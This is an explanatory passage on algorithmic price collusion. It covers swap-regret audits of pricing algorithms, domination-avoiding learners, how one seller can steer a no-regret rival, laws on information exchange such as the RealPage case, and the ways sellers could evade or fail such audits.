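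The paper also strengthens the case for requiring low swap regret. It shows that in a market where neither seller has private information, one seller can steer a mean-based rival, as described earlier, so that both charge high prices for a constant share of rounds. Both earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, yet neither has lasting external regret. They could not earn this much if both had low swap regret, because their average play would then be a correlated equilibrium.

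Real collusion can also pass the audit if the auditor is unsure of a seller's cost. In 100 simulations of the market with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, each lasting a million rounds, Q-learning sellers choose among 19 prices and usually settle on 0.60 and 0.65. The first seller's estimated regret is about 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 if the auditor assumes a cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller fails if the auditor knows its cost and passes if the auditor considers a cost of 0.3 plausible. It can pass without the seller or its algorithm lying about costs, because the high price happens to be the one that a less efficient seller would choose.

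The comparison with 0.006 leaves out the margin for error. With 19 prices and so little exploration, the margin after a million rounds would be about 150 at a 5 per cent chance of error. No price in this market exceeds 0.95, so no seller could have passed the full test.

The paper suggests that regulators investigate what costs are reasonable in the industry, and that suppliers of pricing software record the costs their clients enter. In US law, this would combine a per se rule, which prohibits conduct outright, with the rule of reason, under which a court examines the circumstances.

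### Which learning sellers can collude

The 2025 paper's example required one seller to steer the other. Nisan and Zerah study the case where both sellers simply learn, in the logit market that Calvano and Fish used. In their simulations, exponential weights and a related algorithm both reached competitive prices. But they prove that low external regret does not guarantee competitive prices. In a market where customers must buy from one of the two sellers, some pairs of algorithms with no external regret sustain arbitrarily high prices.

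Nisan and Zerah then identify a large class of algorithms, called domination-avoiding, that cannot collude with one another in this market. These algorithms almost never play an action that is empirically dominated, meaning that one particular alternative has done better in almost every round so far. The class includes all mean-based algorithms, such as exponential weights, and all algorithms that minimise swap regret. The latter belong to it because a seller builds up swap regret if it keeps charging one price while another keeps doing better.

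When both sellers use domination-avoiding algorithms, they rule out high prices in stages. Suppose customers must buy from one of them, each unit costs 1, price sensitivity is 4 and no price can exceed 3. The competitive price is 1.50. Against a rival that charges at most 3, a price of 2.58 always earns more than any higher price, so both sellers learn to charge no more than 2.58. Once they do, 2.24 earns more than any higher price, and the upper limit then falls to 1.97, 1.78 and eventually close to 1.50. The same process raises prices that are too low. In the limit, both sellers almost always charge within two price steps of the competitive price.

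This result shows that low swap regret is sufficient but not necessary for competitive prices in this market, since prices are also competitive when both sellers use exponential weights. A regulator might still prefer low swap regret, the stricter standard, because a strategic rival can steer an algorithm that uses exponential weights.

The theorem does not cover sellers with foresight. A domination-avoiding algorithm can't collude even if, like Calvano's sellers, it remembers past prices and learns separately for each situation. Calvano's sellers collude because they value future payoffs. They turn down an immediate gain from undercutting if it leads to lower profits later, whereas a domination-avoiding algorithm cannot keep choosing a price that does worse in almost every round. Nisan and Zerah regard the exclusion of foresight as the main limitation of their result, since sufficiently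 clever agents will have foresight.

### High prices without threats

A rule that binds only one of two sellers may leave prices high. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran, Natalie Collina and three co-authors showed that an ordinary no-regret seller and a rival that optimises against it can sustain high prices without either threatening the other.

Prices can stay high when only one of two sellers minimises swap regret. Suppose sellers A and B make units that cost nothing to produce, the cheaper seller gets every customer, and prices run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. If both minimised swap regret, the price would fall almost to zero. Suppose instead that only A does, while B charges 1.00 half the time and 0.50 the other half, at random, and never reacts to A. If A charges 0.99, it sells in half the rounds and averages 0.495. If it charges 0.49, it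 always sells but averages only 0.49. A therefore learns to charge 0.99. B sells when it charges 0.50 and averages 0.25, and customers pay an average of about 0.75.

Both sellers earn far more than they would under competition. A has no swap regret, but B has swap regret of 0.73 per round because it could have earned 0.98 per round by always charging 0.98. Auditing B would therefore expose the arrangement, as noted in the 2025 paper on the refined audit. If the law covered only A, or if B could hide its records, the high prices would remain.

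With more sellers, one compliant seller can do more good. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, study $N$ sellers in a market of this kind whose strategies form an equilibrium of the repeated game. One of them then switches to a strategy with no external regret. If that seller was earning no more than the median profit, the average market price falls to at most

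$$\frac{1+\ln N}{N},$$

plus terms that vanish as the game gets longer and the price steps finer. That is 0.33 with 10 sellers and 0.06 with 100, when the highest possible price is 1. If any $M$ sellers switch, the price is at most $M/e^{M-1}$, or about 0.09 for five sellers, however many others there are.

Prices fall because a seller with no regret always captures a certain share of the available profit, which leaves less for the others to protect. They may not fall all the way, because sellers can choose mild punishments. Suppose all $N$ sellers charge 1 until someone undercuts, and then charge $1/N$ forever. Each earns $1/N$ per round while they cooperate. A seller who undercuts earns a large profit once but at most $1/N$ per round afterwards, so the arrangement is stable, and the price after a seller switches is still about $1/N$.

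These bounds assume that the other sellers do not change their strategies when one switches. If they know which seller has switched and adapt, prices can stay high no matter how many sellers there are. A regulator that announced which sellers it was auditing might give the others this information.

### Laws against information exchange

Lawmakers have mostly focused on the use of shared software and data. In 2024, the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, which makes software that recommends rents, alleging that the software lets landlords share confidential information and align their rents. San Francisco banned automated rent-setting the same year, and California and New York enacted laws on algorithmic pricing in 2025. The Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act was introduced in the US Senate in January 2025 and went to the Judiciary Committee.

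Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that these measures try to suppress implicit communication between algorithms, and that learning is impossible without it. They call a correlated equilibrium information-value-free if each player could ignore its recommendations and do just as well by always playing its best single action. In such an equilibrium, each player has no swap regret and its external regret is not negative.

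Every Nash equilibrium has this property, and a polynomial-time algorithm given all the payoffs can find an equilibrium that has it. The question is whether learners can reach one through play. The paper's simplified proof uses a learner that faces two states and chooses among three actions.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.5 | -1 | 0 |
| State 2 | -1 | 1 | 0 |

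Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds, with State 1 in the first 500 and State 2 in the rest. Assume for simplicity that the learner never has any swap regret. It must then play Action 1 throughout the first 500 rounds, earning 250. After the change it can play Action 1 for at most 250 more rounds, because beyond that it would regret not having replaced Action 1 with Action 3. It can't use Action 3 in State 2 either, since Action 2 would have done better. So it plays Action 2 for at least 250 rounds, and its total payoff is at least 250, while the best single action would have earned 0.

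The learner's external regret is therefore at most -0.25 per round. Its choice of action now reveals valuable information about the state, although it received no information except its own payoffs. The full theorem replaces the changing states with another learner. For any no-swap-regret algorithm, and any opponent algorithm that shifts gradually between two nearly equal actions, there are games in which joint play stays a fixed distance from every information-value-free equilibrium. Algorithms that shift in this way include exponential weights, gradient ascent, and Blum and Mansour's versions of both.

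The authors conclude that a blanket ban on implicit information exchange would also ban the learning that makes prices competitive. They acknowledge that their games are worst cases that may not represent real markets. The theorem uses a different game for each number of rounds, and it does not show that ordinary pricing games behave this way. It also concerns information that sellers infer from their own results, so a law that only prevents competitors from pooling confidential data through the same vendor would still allow this learning. The authors recommend closer scrutiny of shared vendors and of data flows that combine competitors' sensitive information, along with statistical tests and legal protection for algorithms that pass them.

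### Enforcing the rule

Sellers would have a reason to break a swap-regret rule, because an agent in the metagame can often earn more by leading than by minimising its regret. In the market with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, A gains about 0.010 per round from the collusive prices. If the regulator caught one offender in four, the fine would have to exceed 0.04 per round, a quarter of A's competitive profit, for the expected penalty to outweigh this gain. Deterring the small amounts of regret that are hardest to detect would therefore take fairly large fines.

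A seller can also try to manipulate the evidence. It could enter an inflated cost into its software, which would then set high prices that look optimal. It could misreport the probabilities it used, though Hartline and colleagues suggest that cryptography could force sellers to commit to them in advance. It could also ignore what it knows about demand. Like the hare in the first section, an agent that always acts the same way reveals no information that the auditor can use against it.

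The audit examines a record of prices and sales, not the algorithm that produced it. The 2025 paper describes a seller that tosses a coin to decide whether to run a collusive algorithm or a competitive one. If the coin selects the competitive one, the seller passes, even if the auditor knows about the coin. The paper proves that no test based on such records could avoid this, because the records don't show what the seller would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

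Some sellers would break the rule without colluding, including those that are bad at setting prices. A seller that charges too much out of ignorance looks the same as one that does so to lead its rivals to higher prices. Hartline and colleagues consider this acceptable because good algorithms are readily available and a seller has no sound business reason to use a bad one.

It is harder to justify failing a seller that gives up profit now for a lawful gain later. Suppose a shop sells $1-p$ units at price $p$ and pays 0.2 for each. Its best price in a single round is 0.60, which earns 0.16. For the first half of the audited period it charges 0.40 and earns 0.12 a round, hoping to attract customers who will later buy other things. It then charges 0.60 for the rest of the period. Its swap regret at its true cost is 0.02 per round. No single cost makes both prices optimal, and even a cost of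 zero, the most favourable assumption, leaves a regret of 0.01.

That is more than the regret of 0.006 that A had at its true cost when it charged a collusive price. A threshold strict enough to catch A would also fail the shop, unless the regulator allowed for introductory offers. The same would happen to a seller whose costs change during the audit, because the test assumes a fixed cost. The regulator could make exceptions for such cases, but it would have to examine the seller's reasons each time, which the audit was meant to make unnecessary.
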